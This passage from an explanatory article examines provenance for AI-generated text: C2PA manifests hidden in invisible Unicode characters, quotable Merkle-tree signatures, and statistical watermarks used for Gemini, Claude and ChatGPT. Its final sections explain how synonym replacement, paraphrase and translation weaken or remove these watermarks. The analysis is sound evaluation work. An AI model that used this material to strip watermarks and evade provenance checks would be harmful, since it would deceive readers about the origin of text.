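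Version 2.3 introduced the invisible characters as Appendix A.7, the number that now belongs to HTML.

Encypher, a company that sells signing services, maintains a free library for all three methods. On a web page, the script or link element goes in the head, a part of the file that browsers don't display as text. A Python program could start with this line:

```
# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- (address or encoded manifest) -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
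```

Python ignores the line because it starts with a hash sign. *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, the documentation of another library, lists the comment styles for other languages, including SQL, CSS and Markdown. In Markdown, the block can also go in the front matter, a set of settings at the top of the file.

These two methods work for files but not for passages copied out of them. Someone who copies a paragraph from a browser leaves the page's head behind. In structured text, the hash covers every byte outside the block, so it no longer matches if a program merely reindents the code.

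Invisible characters can stay with a passage when someone copies it. But according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a WritersLogic library, C2PA recommends them only where no other method is feasible. Text copied from a chat window is such a case.

### Signing and checking an answer

The invisible characters are variation selectors. Unicode normally uses them to choose the form of the preceding character, such as the color or black-and-white version of an emoji. There are 256 of them, so each can stand for one byte value. C2PA uses the first 16 for the values 0 to 15 and the other 240 for 16 to 255, which lets it write any manifest as a string of selectors.

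Suppose a provider wants to sign the 48-byte answer "It's fine to freeze soup, but don't refreeze it." Its software:

1. normalizes the answer to Unicode form NFC and hashes the UTF-8 bytes,
2. puts the hash into an assertion, together with the position and length of the range that the manifest will occupy, which here starts right after byte 48,
3. builds the claim and signs it,
4. adds a short header with a format label, a version number and the manifest's length,
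5. converts the header and manifest to variation selectors and appends them to the answer, after one other invisible character that marks the start.

C2PA calls the result of the last step a wrapper. The hash must exclude the wrapper because the manifest can't contain a hash of itself. The software also has to record the length of the excluded range before the manifest is finished, so it reserves space with padding and fills in the numbers later.

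To check the answer, a program finds the wrapper, decodes the manifest and verifies the signature, certificate and assertions. Then it turns to the text. Under version 2.3, it:

1. confirms that the wrapper occupies exactly the range excluded in the manifest,
2. removes the wrapper,
3. normalizes the remaining text to NFC,
4. hashes the UTF-8 bytes and compares the result with the signed hash.

If $m$ is the text that arrived, $w$ the wrapper and $h$ the signed hash, the last step succeeds when

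$$H\big(\text{NFC}(m \text{ without } w)\big) = h.$$

According to the WritersLogic documentation, the standard normalizes the text because a clipboard may deliver it in any Unicode form. But the order of the steps could defeat this. The manifest gives the excluded range in bytes, which WritersLogic counts in the text as stored. If a program rewrites a one-character é as an e plus an accent, the text grows by one byte and the wrapper moves. A checker that follows the steps literally would then reject the manifest before normalizing the text. This can't happen to the soup answer, which has no accents, but it could affect most French texts.

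NFC doesn't even out other differences, so a curly apostrophe, an extra space or another kind of line ending still changes the hash.

The wrapper can also be far longer than the answer. An example manifest in the specification is 4,213 bytes long. In plain text it would become 4,213 invisible characters of three or four bytes each, or up to 16,852 bytes in total. A website that limits the length of posts might reject the soup answer or cut off part of its wrapper.

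### Copying, editing and quoting

Under the rules in version 2.3, ordinary handling has these results:

| What people or programs do | What happens to the wrapper | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole text with every character | Stays intact | Valid |
| Remove all invisible characters | Disappears | No manifest found |
| Remove some invisible characters | Breaks | Rejected |
| Change one word | Stays intact | Rejected |
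| Quote the first sentence of several | Stays behind | No manifest found |
| Quote the last sentence with its wrapper | Moves to another position | Rejected |
| Paste two signed answers together | Both remain | Rejected |
| Take a screenshot | Disappears | No manifest found |

Text with a missing manifest looks like any other unsigned text, so readers can't infer anything from the absence. A rejected manifest can mislead them, because C2PA describes a hash that doesn't match as "indicating tampering". Someone who corrects a spelling mistake and keeps the wrapper therefore makes the text look more suspicious than if the wrapper had disappeared.

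C2PA requires checkers to reject a partial copy and asks them, if possible, to tell the user that it seems to be a fragment of a longer signed text. They can do this only if the copy includes some of the wrapper. Someone copying an answer could stop selecting at the final period and miss the wrapper.

When someone pastes two signed answers together, neither can be verified, even if every word is unchanged. The first wrapper is still in the right place, but the hash now also covers the second answer and its wrapper, so it no longer matches. The second wrapper is no longer at the range its manifest gives. C2PA has an error code for text with several valid wrappers, and Encypher's library reports this error whenever it finds more than one.

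An editing program that supports C2PA could sign the combined text and include the two old manifests as "ingredients". The reader could then verify the signatures on the old manifests, but couldn't check their hashes of the text, because the separate answers no longer exist. The reader would have to rely on the new signer to know which words came from where. The standard does allow an assertion to refer to part of a document, and one of its examples labels a paragraph in a Word file as edited by an AI assistant.

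The strict check that rejects honest quotations also prevents most misattribution. If the check succeeds, the visible text is what the provider signed, apart from differences in how Unicode encodes the same characters. For example, deleting "not" from a signed warning makes the manifest invalid.

### How well invisible characters survive

The rules only determine what a checker does with the characters it receives. How many it receives depends on the software that handled the text beforehand, and there is little evidence about this. Encypher states that the characters "persist through copy-paste operations", but its documentation includes no test results, and the company has a commercial interest in the method.

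The test of planted characters described earlier didn't use C2PA wrappers, but it gives a rough idea of how well they would survive. A wrapper would probably have lasted on Wikipedia and Reddit but not when copied from a PDF, because a manifest can't be verified with parts missing. WritersLogic has added an optional checksum, which isn't part of C2PA's format, so that its library detects a damaged wrapper instead of decoding it into wrong bytes.

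The visible characters must also stay unchanged, because substitutions like those Czuma found in PubMed's abstracts would invalidate the hash even if every invisible character survived.

Some programs, such as the watermark checker by Feng and colleagues, deliberately remove invisible characters. Even an intact manifest is useless if the reader's software doesn't look for it. C2PA allows a checker to support only one version of the specification, so a conforming program built for version 2.2 may not recognize manifests in plain text.

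### The objection from Unicode

In January 2026, Constable and Hadley, who work on the Unicode Standard, raised the scheme with the committee responsible for the standard. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (2026), they argue that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that doesn't conform to the standard. Unicode has binding rules on how variation selectors may combine with other characters, and a long run of selectors used to encode bytes violates these rules. Constable and Hadley acknowledge that the section with the rules doesn't explicitly mention conformance, and they ask whether the standard is clear enough. Their paper is background for a discussion and makes no proposal.

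Unicode has also deprecated or abandoned several mechanisms for invisible metadata, including characters that marked the language of a text and others that attached notes to it. In 2025 the committee considered a proposal for two control characters to declare the use of AI. Reviewers replied that such information belongs in a higher layer of markup, and that control characters can disrupt searching and the software that arranges letters on the screen. The committee generally agreed and asked for a public explanation of the problems.

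C2PA's designers chose this method because they wanted people to be able to copy and paste text as usual, with the provenance record attached. Constable and Hadley quote the designers' explanation that variation selectors are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" but still valid Unicode. They also concede that C2PA recommends placing the characters where they are unlikely to affect searching or the display of letters, and therefore doubt that the committee's earlier comments would have been an adequate response to C2PA.

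The harm to other software seems small, since the wrapper is a single run at the end of the text. Ignoring Unicode's rules is a greater risk to the manifest itself, because a program may delete the stray variation selectors that encode it. The Unicode Standard gives them no meaning there, so C2PA would have little basis for asking the program's developer to keep them.

Constable and Hadley suggest that the coming European rules on marking AI output may explain the urgency. They write that people who work on Unicode might think those rules apply to formats such as PDF and HTML rather than plain text.

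### Unsigned bytes and other criticisms

A C2PA manifest embedded in a file sits in a range of bytes that the hash does not cover. C2PA warns that an attacker may be able to use excluded ranges and padding to insert data that affects how a program uses the file, without invalidating the hash. A checker must therefore confirm that the manifest's range contains only the manifest and permitted padding. The signing software must also choose ranges where inserted data cannot materially change how a program interprets the content.

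XML Signature left a similar duty largely to application developers, many of whom overlooked it, whereas C2PA makes it part of the check. For plain text, the checker must also confirm that the wrapper and the excluded range match exactly. These precautions are sensible, but they only work if developers implement them correctly.

The published criticism of C2PA mostly concerns other parts of the system. Golaszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, studied versions 2.2 to 2.4 and some of the software that implements them. They conclude that C2PA achieves none of its claimed security goals, although they consider the underlying cryptography sound. Their main findings are:

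- Conforming checkers don't have to look up whether the issuer has revoked a certificate, so an attacker can continue to use a stolen key.
- An attacker can replace a time-stamp without detection. Checkers then display the new date without noting that it may not be the original one.
- Conforming checkers sometimes give contradictory results for the same file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute this partly to missing information and overly liberal rules, and partly to a certification program that doesn't examine source code.

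The study isn't specific to text, but text manifests use the same certificates and time-stamps. Someone who stole a chatbot provider's key could sign any sentence, and some checkers might accept the signature even after the issuer had revoked the certificate. Disagreement between programs is also a known problem in single sign-on.

### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA includes a method, called soft binding, for recovering manifests that files have lost. A soft binding identifies content either approximately, by a fingerprint (a set of measurable properties that near-duplicates share), or by an invisible watermark inside it. A manifest may have any number of soft bindings, but no more than one hard binding.

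For a chatbot answer, recovery would work like this:

1. The provider records a soft binding in the manifest and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
2. Someone finds the answer without its wrapper. Their software computes the fingerprint or reads the watermark.
3. The software sends the result to the repository through a standard interface, the Soft Binding Resolution API, and receives the matching manifest.
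4. It verifies the manifest's signature and compares the exact hash with the text.

If only the wrapper is missing, the exact hash still matches and the recovery is complete. If the words have changed too, the hash fails, and the soft-binding match is only evidence that the text resembles something the provider signed. C2PA therefore forbids using a soft binding as a hard one.

Manifest repositories don't depend on invisible characters. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends repositories for formats that can't hold a manifest and gives text as an example, even though the specification now has methods for embedding manifests in text. A repository raises the same privacy problems for the provider as a log of every answer.

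Most evidence that soft binding works comes from media other than text. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) presents a benchmark for images, audio and video but not text. It notes that the C2PA standard doesn't specify how well a method must survive processing or how often it may produce false positives. Version 2.4 of the standard only recommends choosing a method from C2PA's list.

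Short texts would be especially hard to fingerprint. If many users ask whether soup can be frozen, they may receive nearly the same answer, so one fingerprint could match many manifests. A match might then identify the provider but not the conversation.

Soft binding also brings back a risk that the exact hash avoids, which is that content can be matched to a manifest made for something else. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a study of images, cites security research in which specially made content matched the soft binding of a different item and inherited its provenance record. A small edit to text could have a similar effect. If someone changes "don't refreeze it" to "do refreeze it", a tolerant fingerprint could still lead to the provider's genuine manifest. The exact hash would no longer match, which would alert the reader to a change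 if the software reported it prominently. But the manifest normally contains only a hash of the answer, so the reader would need a stored copy of the original to see which word had changed.

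## Signatures that allow quotation

Readers can't check a quotation against a C2PA manifest. A provider could sign every sentence separately, but anyone could rearrange the sentences, as with the prices in Hill's example. Quotable signatures avoid both problems. The signer signs the whole text once, and anyone who has the text and its signature can derive a valid signature for an excerpt without the private key or the signer's help. Readers check the excerpt with the signer's ordinary public key.

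*Quotable Signatures using Merkle Trees* (Kreutzer, Niederhagen and colleagues, 2019) proposed building such signatures from hashes so that readers could verify news on social media. *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes* (Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues, 2023) added a definition of security, a proof that the construction meets it, and limits on the size of the signatures.

### From eight words to one hash

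The construction uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many pieces of data into one. The pieces can be words, sentences or paragraphs. Boyar and colleagues use the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the dog" as their example. To sign this sentence, the signer:

1. hashes each of the eight words,
2. joins the hashes in neighboring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes,
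3. repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left,
4. signs the root with an ordinary digital signature.

```
                        root
          h1234                       h5678
   h12           h34           h56           h78
h1     h2     h3     h4     h5     h6     h7     h8
The    quick  brown  fox    jumps  over   the    dog
```

If $w_i$ is word $i$ and $\|$ joins strings, the first two rows of hashes are

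$$h_i = H(00 \,\|\, w_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(01 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \quad \text{and so on.}$$

The prefix marks whether the hash covers a word (00) or a pair of hashes (01). When the number of words isn't a power of two, some branches are one level shorter. Everyone has to build the tree in the same shape, or the roots won't match.

Now suppose someone wants to quote words three to five, "brown fox jumps". They rebuild the tree from the full sentence and pass on the three words with the signature on the root, the words' positions, the length of the sentence and three hashes: $h_{12}$, $h_6$ and $h_{78}$. These hashes stand in for the missing words. The verifier hashes the three quoted words to get $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_5$, then works upward:

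$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{34} &= H(01 \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4) & h_{56} &= H(01 \,\|\, h_5 \,\|\, h_6) \\
h_{1234} &= H(01 \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}) & h_{5678} &= H(01 \,\|\, h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78}) \\
\text{root} &= H(01 \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678})
\end{aligned}
$$

Finally, the verifier checks the signature on the root. Changing "fox" to "cat" or swapping "brown" and "fox" would change the root, and the signature check would fail. The verifier never sees the other five words. Someone who receives this quote can also shorten it to "fox jumps" and derive a valid signature for that without the original sentence.

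### What counts as a forgery

The security definition lets the attacker have any texts they like signed. The attacker succeeds by producing a text that has a valid signature but isn't a quotation from any of those texts. A scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of success. A chatbot's users would have much the same ability to get texts signed, so the definition suits model providers.

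The proof considers two cases. If the root of the forged text is new, the attacker has forged an ordinary signature. If it matches the root of a text that the signer did sign, two different inputs somewhere in the trees must have the same hash. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{signature}} + \epsilon_{\text{hash}},$$

the chance of breaking the signature algorithm plus the chance of finding such a pair of inputs.

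Without the prefixes 00 and 01, the proof wouldn't work, because an attacker could replace the last two words with a single false "word" consisting of their two hashes without changing the root. The result would look like gibberish in prose, but it would still be a forgery under the definition. Boyar and colleagues took the prefixes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates.

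### The size of a quote's proof

A continuous quote from a text of $n$ words needs at most

$$2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil - 2$$

hashes, however long the quote is. The limit for eight words is four, and "fox jumps" reaches it because the quote straddles the middle of the tree. If the quoter can skip words, a quote of $t$ words needs at most

$$t\big(\lceil \log_2 n \rceil - \lceil \log_2 t \rceil - 1\big) + 2^{\lceil \log_2 t \rceil}$$

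hashes. For an article of 1,000 words and hashes of 32 bytes, the limits are:

| Quote | Hashes, at most | Bytes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 10 | 320 |
| Any continuous passage | 18 | 576 |
| 100 scattered words | 328 | 10,496 |
| Every second word | 500 | 16,000 |

The ordinary signature and the word positions add to this size. For a continuous passage, the total is still far smaller than C2PA's example manifest. Quoting every second word would take more space than the article itself, and Boyar and colleagues note that the quoter could then send the full text instead. Computing time hardly matters, since signing the article takes 1,999 hashes and one signature, and a laptop can compute hundreds of thousands of hashes per second.

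### Older signatures that permit changes

Cryptographers had already designed several kinds of signature that let other people change a document. *Content Extraction Signatures* (Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng, 2002), presented at a conference in 2001, describes signatures that let the signer specify which parts others may extract. Homomorphic signatures, formally defined in 2002, are more general. They let anyone convert a signature on one document into a signature on another, as long as the two are related in a way the scheme permits. One type is the redactable signature, which lets anyone black out parts of a document.

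*Sanitizable Signatures* (Ateniese, Chou and colleagues, 2005) describes a scheme that also allows new words. The signer names a censor and marks the passages that this censor may rewrite. In one example, a hospital has to remove patients' identities from medical records before researchers see them. A study of an epidemic may need exact treatment dates, while a cancer study may need only the time between treatments, so the censor can prepare a different version for each.

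| Signature | Who can change the text | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Content extraction | Anyone | Removing parts, within the signer's rules |
| Redactable | Anyone | Blacking out parts |
| Sanitizable | The named censor | Rewriting the marked passages |
| Quotable | Anyone | Removing everything outside the quote |

Sanitizable signatures would be a poor way to prove what a chatbot wrote. Readers may know which passages the censor could have changed, but they can't tell whether the censor changed them. A valid signature could therefore cover words that the provider had never seen, although the provider would have agreed in advance to allow such changes. In a dispute, the provider can prove to a court whether the censor changed the text, but that doesn't help someone reading a post online.

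The main difference between redactable and quotable signatures is that a redactable signature has to keep the removed text secret. In the example above, $h_6$ is the hash of a single word, so anyone can recover "over" by hashing common words until one matches. This is harmless for a published article, but a name next to a quoted passage in a private conversation could leak in the same way.

Strict redactable signatures also hide whether anything is missing between two quoted words, but Boyar and colleagues consider it essential that readers can see where words were removed. Some of these schemes are slow too, because they need a public-key operation for each word. Early redactable signatures hid the removed words but showed how many there were and where they had been, which seems the better compromise for excerpts from private chats.

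### Exact words and agreed units

Quotable signatures allow people to leave words out but not to alter them. Verification fails if a straight apostrophe in "don't" becomes curly, a typo is corrected, or a letter is capitalized to start a sentence. Accepting changed words requires a different construction, such as the robust signatures of Lin and colleagues. Text added around a quote, such as an email footer, is harmless as long as the software shows exactly which words it verified.

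The signer and verifier also have to split the text into the same units. If the units are words, they must agree on whether a comma belongs to the word before it and whether "well-known" is one word or two. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so splitting them would need another rule. Such disagreements made Bileve reject most unmodified texts.

If the hashes cover only the words, the text can still be verified after rewrapping that would break a DKIM signature. But the reader then has no proof of where paragraphs began or how code was indented.

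Boyar and colleagues leave the choice of unit to each application. In some texts, sentences are easier to agree on than words, and they make the proof smaller. If the 1,000-word article has 50 sentences, a continuous quote needs at most 10 hashes instead of 18, but quotes must consist of whole sentences. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes signatures that stay valid when someone crops a photograph, the visual equivalent of quoting. They involve a similar compromise, since dividing the image into larger blocks makes the full signature smaller but cropping less precise, because the edges of the crop have to follow the blocks.

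### Accurate quotes that mislead

Suppose a provider signs "It's fine to freeze soup, but don't refreeze it" with words as the units. Someone can leave out words four to seven and derive a valid signature for "It's fine to refreeze it". Under the security definition this isn't a forgery, because all the words come from the signed answer and are in their original order.

Software can use the positions in the signature to show the gap, as in "It's fine to […] refreeze it". Boyar and colleagues planned a browser extension that would mark missing text and link to the original article. This helps careful readers, but honest quotations contain such marks too, so many people would probably ignore them.

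The signer could also forbid gaps, but that wouldn't prevent the quote "refreeze it", which is continuous and reverses the advice. Boyar and colleagues suggest that a newspaper might forbid quoting only part of a sentence that contains a negative, such as "not" or "never". The list of negatives would have to include contractions like "don't", and it would still miss words such as "unless". The verifier would also need a way to enforce the rule, since someone who sees only "refreeze it" can't tell that the rest of the sentence contained a negative.

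Making the sentence the smallest unit is simpler and safer, because people could then quote the soup answer only in full. But a whole sentence can still mislead when quoted without its context. If a chatbot lists common myths about frozen food, someone can quote one of the myths without the sentence that introduces the list.

### News articles and chatbot answers

Quotable signatures suit news because readers can usually look up the original. Boyar and colleagues argue that people judge a story partly by who published it, but often can't remember the publisher when they see the story on social media. In their proposal, a newspaper automatically signs each article it publishes. When a reader copies a passage, the newspaper's website puts the passage and its signature on the clipboard, along with a plain-text copy. A social network that supports signatures can verify the pasted quote, while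 other sites receive the plain text.

With this arrangement, readers have to trust the social network to check the signature properly. The planned browser extension would do the check on the reader's own computer, but people would have to install it. They would also have to learn that a verified quote can still be false.

Boyar and colleagues had not tested whether signed quotes help readers, but they proposed an experiment on whether people would remember the publisher better. The Digital Democracy Centre's *Trust and News Authenticity*, a page about a University of Southern Denmark project to sign journalism, describes a large-scale test but gives no results. The nearest evidence concerns pictures. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports that labels increased trust in an experiment where 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway judged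 previews of news articles. If labels on quotes had the same effect, they would make a misleading excerpt more convincing too.

There is no public sign that any publisher or model provider uses quotable signatures, or that anyone has published a version for model output. Merkle trees do appear in other work on language models, but not for quoting text. *CoIn* (2025), for example, uses one to check whether a provider has overstated the number of hidden reasoning tokens it charges for. The provider hands over the root of a tree built from numerical fingerprints of the tokens, and an auditor checks some of the fingerprints against that root.

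In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) present the closest proposal for sharing parts of a conversation. They point out that courts already use chatbot conversations as evidence, although users can edit exported text and providers can change what a sharing link shows. Their system treats each question and its answer as one unit. Merkle trees combine all of an account's conversations into a single root, which the user and the provider both sign. In a Python prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 KB of text.

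To share selected exchanges, the system links them into a new chain of hashes, and the user and provider both sign the last hash. The recipient can verify the result without relying on the provider's website, even if the user later deletes the conversation. But the provider has to cooperate each time someone shares something. Users also have to share whole exchanges rather than single sentences, which keeps each question with its answer. A user could still share one exchange and leave out a later one in which the model corrected itself.

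## The watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT text

A quotable signature fails if one apostrophe changes. A statistical watermark can survive that and much larger changes, because its evidence is spread over hundreds of word choices. Google has marked Gemini's text this way since 2024. Anthropic started with Claude in August 2026 and OpenAI with ChatGPT in October, both to comply with new EU rules.

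### How a model chooses the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, uses the prompt "The capital of Germany is" as an example. The model receives it as five numbers, one for each token: 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. Its score $s_w$ for each possible next token $w$ then determines that token's probability:

$$P_w = \frac{e^{s_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{s_v/\tau}}$$

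The temperature setting, $\tau$, controls how strongly the model favors the most likely tokens. Two other settings, top_k and top_p, exclude unlikely tokens. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The watermarks now in use change how this random draw is made. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. Normally a random number decides between them. With the watermark, the software computes that number from a secret key and the previous few words, so anyone with the key can later recompute it and check whether the text matches. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which presents the French AI company Mistral's own watermark, compares this to replacing coin tosses with a secret sequence of heads and tails. The sequence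 looks random to everyone else, but someone who knows it can recognize it, because 12 ordinary coin tosses would all match it only about once in 4,096 tries.

How much a key can do at each step depends on how much choice the model has. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H(P) = -\sum_w P_w \log_2 P_w$$

A choice between two equally likely words has 1 bit of entropy. If one word has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. When a word has no real alternative, the watermark key cannot affect the choice. Anthropic's example is "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

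### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known early method in 2023. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant $\delta$ to each green token's score, which multiplies its odds against any red token by $e^\delta$.

Suppose $\delta$ is 2, "overcast" is green and "grey" is red. The chance of "overcast" rises from 50% to 88%. If "Mathematica" is red and has a probability of 99.9%, a green alternative rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The model will still almost always write the right word, but it is seven times as likely to write a wrong one. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the general loss of quality as modest but measurable. Newer methods try to avoid it.

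The test for a green-list watermark is simple. The detector divides the text into tokens, rebuilds the lists with the key and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the prompt or the model. If $g$ of $T$ tokens are green and the green list contains a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the score is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

This is how many standard deviations the count is above the average for unmarked text. The formula treats the tokens as independent, so repeating a phrase that happens to be green could inflate the score. The detector therefore counts each combination of a token and its context only once, as *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) explains.

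### Excerpts and mixed texts

The formula shows what happens when people quote a marked answer or paste it into a longer text. In these examples, half the vocabulary is green:

| Text | Green tokens | z | Chance of this score without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 130 of 200 | 4.2 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Excerpt | 26 of 40 | 1.9 | About 1 in 35 |
| Whole answer and 200 unmarked tokens, 100 of them green | 230 of 400 | 3.0 | About 1 in 740 |

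A detector with a 1% false positive rate requires a score of at least 2.33. It would find the watermark in the whole answer and in the mixed text, but not in the excerpt, even though 65% of the tokens are green in both the excerpt and the whole answer. At that share, $z = 0.3\sqrt{T}$, so a quarter of the text gives half the score, and a passage needs about 60 tokens to reach the threshold.

Unmarked text dilutes the signal. If someone adds $U$ unmarked tokens to the whole answer and half of them are green, the score becomes

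$$z = \frac{60}{\sqrt{200 + U}},$$

which drops below 2.33 at around 465 added tokens. A detector that scores a long report as a whole can therefore miss a marked paragraph in it. Scoring each paragraph separately helps, but every extra test is another chance of a false positive, so the threshold has to go up.

The watermark still gives some evidence for the excerpt and the mixed text, whereas a C2PA manifest would give none. But it doesn't show where the marked words are, so the reader can't tell from the mixed text's score of 3.0 which half the model wrote.

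### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. The method leaves the model's scores alone. It draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities and has them compete in a tournament. In each round, a function computes a value for each candidate from the key and the preceding tokens, and the candidate with the higher value goes through. A small tournament for the sentence about the weather could look like this:

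```
Candidates drawn       overcast    grey        grey    windy
Value in round 1           1         0           0       1
Winners                    overcast                windy
Value in round 2               0                     1
Next word                            windy
```

The same word can enter more than once, and chance decides ties. Adding rounds makes the watermark stronger.

On average, the tournament doesn't favor any word. Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" 50% each, and the software draws only two candidates. Half the time they are different, and the key determines which one wins. The chance of "overcast" is then 75% overall if the key favors it in this context, and 25% if the key favors "grey". Both cases are equally likely, so the average is still 50%. Nemecek and colleagues note that SynthID-Text also has a configuration that distorts the probabilities in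 return for a stronger signal.

The simplest detector computes the values again and averages them. If each value is 0 or 1 with equal chance, unmarked text averages 0.5. With a single round and two candidates, marked text averages

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\Big(1 - \sum_w P_w^2\Big).$$

The average score is 0.625 when two words are equally likely, but only 0.505 when one has a probability of 99%. The signal, which is the excess over 0.5, is then about 25 times weaker. Because evidence grows with the square root of length, a detector would need about 640 times as many tokens to reach the same confidence. Factual statements and computer code contain many such predictable tokens, so they may carry almost no watermark even when Claude wrote all of the text.

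In practice, SynthID-Text uses a more sensitive Bayesian detector. No formula gives its false positive rate, so *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* calibrates the detector separately for each key. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes an open-source release that includes an example of how to train detectors. According to Nemecek and colleagues, Google's released detector classifies text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain.

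A side effect of watermarking is that two users who ask the same question may get more similar answers than they would from an unmarked model, because a fixed key leads to the same choices whenever the context is the same. Varying the random seed reduces this similarity.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI designed its watermark, textGrain, to limit this loss of variety. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, gave a simplified example in an interview with the newspaper *China Science Daily* (Fan 樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). A sentence could continue with "warm" or "cold", each with a probability of 50%. Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across all keys stays at 50%, and the choice is still partly random with any given key.

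Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the full method. At each step, the software:

1. uses the key and the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into groups,
2. fills a table with random numbers, with a row for each group and a fixed number of columns, and picks one column,
3. shifts probability toward the groups with high numbers in that column, while keeping each group's average over all columns unchanged,
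4. draws a group, then a token from it according to the model's original probabilities.

An "entropy budget" $\beta$, between 0 and 1, limits the shift in the third step. If $P$ is the model's original distribution and $Q$ the shifted one, then

$$H(P) - \text{average } H(Q) \le \beta H(P).$$

In Li's example, the watermark's shift reduces the entropy of the choice from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, or by 12%. Gumbel-max, an older method proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, removes all the entropy because the key and context determine the next token. The model therefore tends to give identical answers to identical prompts.

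To detect the mark, the software rebuilds the table and gives each token a number $Y_t$ between 0 and 1, depending on how high its group's random number was. It then adds up

$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln(1 - Y_t).$$

In unmarked text each term averages 1, so a 200-token passage scores about 200. Marked text scores higher. At this length, a threshold of about 234 gives a false positive rate of 1%.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, statisticians at the University of Pennsylvania, prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Gumbel-max in heavily edited, predictable text. They consider a text of $n$ tokens in which a share of about $n^{-p}$ keeps the watermark, while the chance of any token other than the likeliest shrinks like $n^{-q}$. As the text gets longer, a detector can eventually succeed when

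$$p + q < \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ for textGrain,} \qquad 2p + q < 1 \ \text{ for Gumbel-max.}$$

With $q = 0.4$, for instance, $p$ must be below 0.1 for textGrain but only below 0.3 for Gumbel-max. In a text of 10,000 tokens, this very roughly means that 40% of the tokens have to keep the mark for textGrain and 6% for Gumbel-max. The theorem ignores constant factors, so it can't predict detection rates for ordinary answers. It also doesn't show that preserving variety has to weaken a watermark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace textGrain's weakness to the fixed number of columns, and they construct a toy method that has the same entropy loss but remains detectable where textGrain does not.

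### Reformatting and editing

Reformatting has little effect on these watermarks, because the evidence is in the choice and order of the words. The mark remains if someone changes the font, rewraps the lines or converts the text to a PDF. It also survives a screenshot, as long as someone can transcribe the words. Programs that delete invisible characters don't affect it, because it doesn't use any.

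Some formatting changes alter tokens. Removing Markdown asterisks removes tokens from the text, and a curly apostrophe may produce a different token from a straight one. The detector also has to split the text into tokens again, but a different split spoils the scores of only a few tokens, whereas with Bileve it invalidated the whole text.

Replacing words does more damage. If the random value for each token depends on the $h$ tokens before it, changing one token spoils up to $h + 1$ scores. When someone replaces a share $e$ of the tokens at random, the share with usable scores is

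$$(1 - e)^{h+1}.$$

When a token's score also depends on the four tokens before it, replacing 10% of the text leaves 59% of the scores usable, and replacing 25% leaves 24%. An excerpt loses only the scores of its first four tokens, because some of their context is missing.

In OpenAI's own tests, watermark detection also dropped steeply, to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. The target false positive rate was 1%. Rijo (2026) reports the results for unedited psychology texts in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, and Fan details the editing test.

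| Passage | Words replaced with synonyms | Watermarks found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, psychology | None | About 80% |
| 400 tokens, psychology | None | About 95% |
| 400 tokens, editing test | None | 92% |
| 400 tokens, editing test | 10% | 66% |
| 400 tokens, editing test | 25% | 17% |

The 17% should therefore be compared with the 92% for passages of the same length before editing, not the 80% for shorter passages. Psychology is also a favorable subject because it leaves the model plenty of choice. OpenAI found substantially lower rates in mathematics. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

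Small edits to a long answer usually leave enough of the watermark to detect, whether they correct a few typos or reverse a warning by deleting "not". A positive result is therefore not evidence that the wording is intact.

Paraphrase and translation change most of the tokens. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens the watermark and that translation destroys it. They also cite a theoretical result that someone who can judge a text's quality and generate new versions can remove any watermark that preserves quality.

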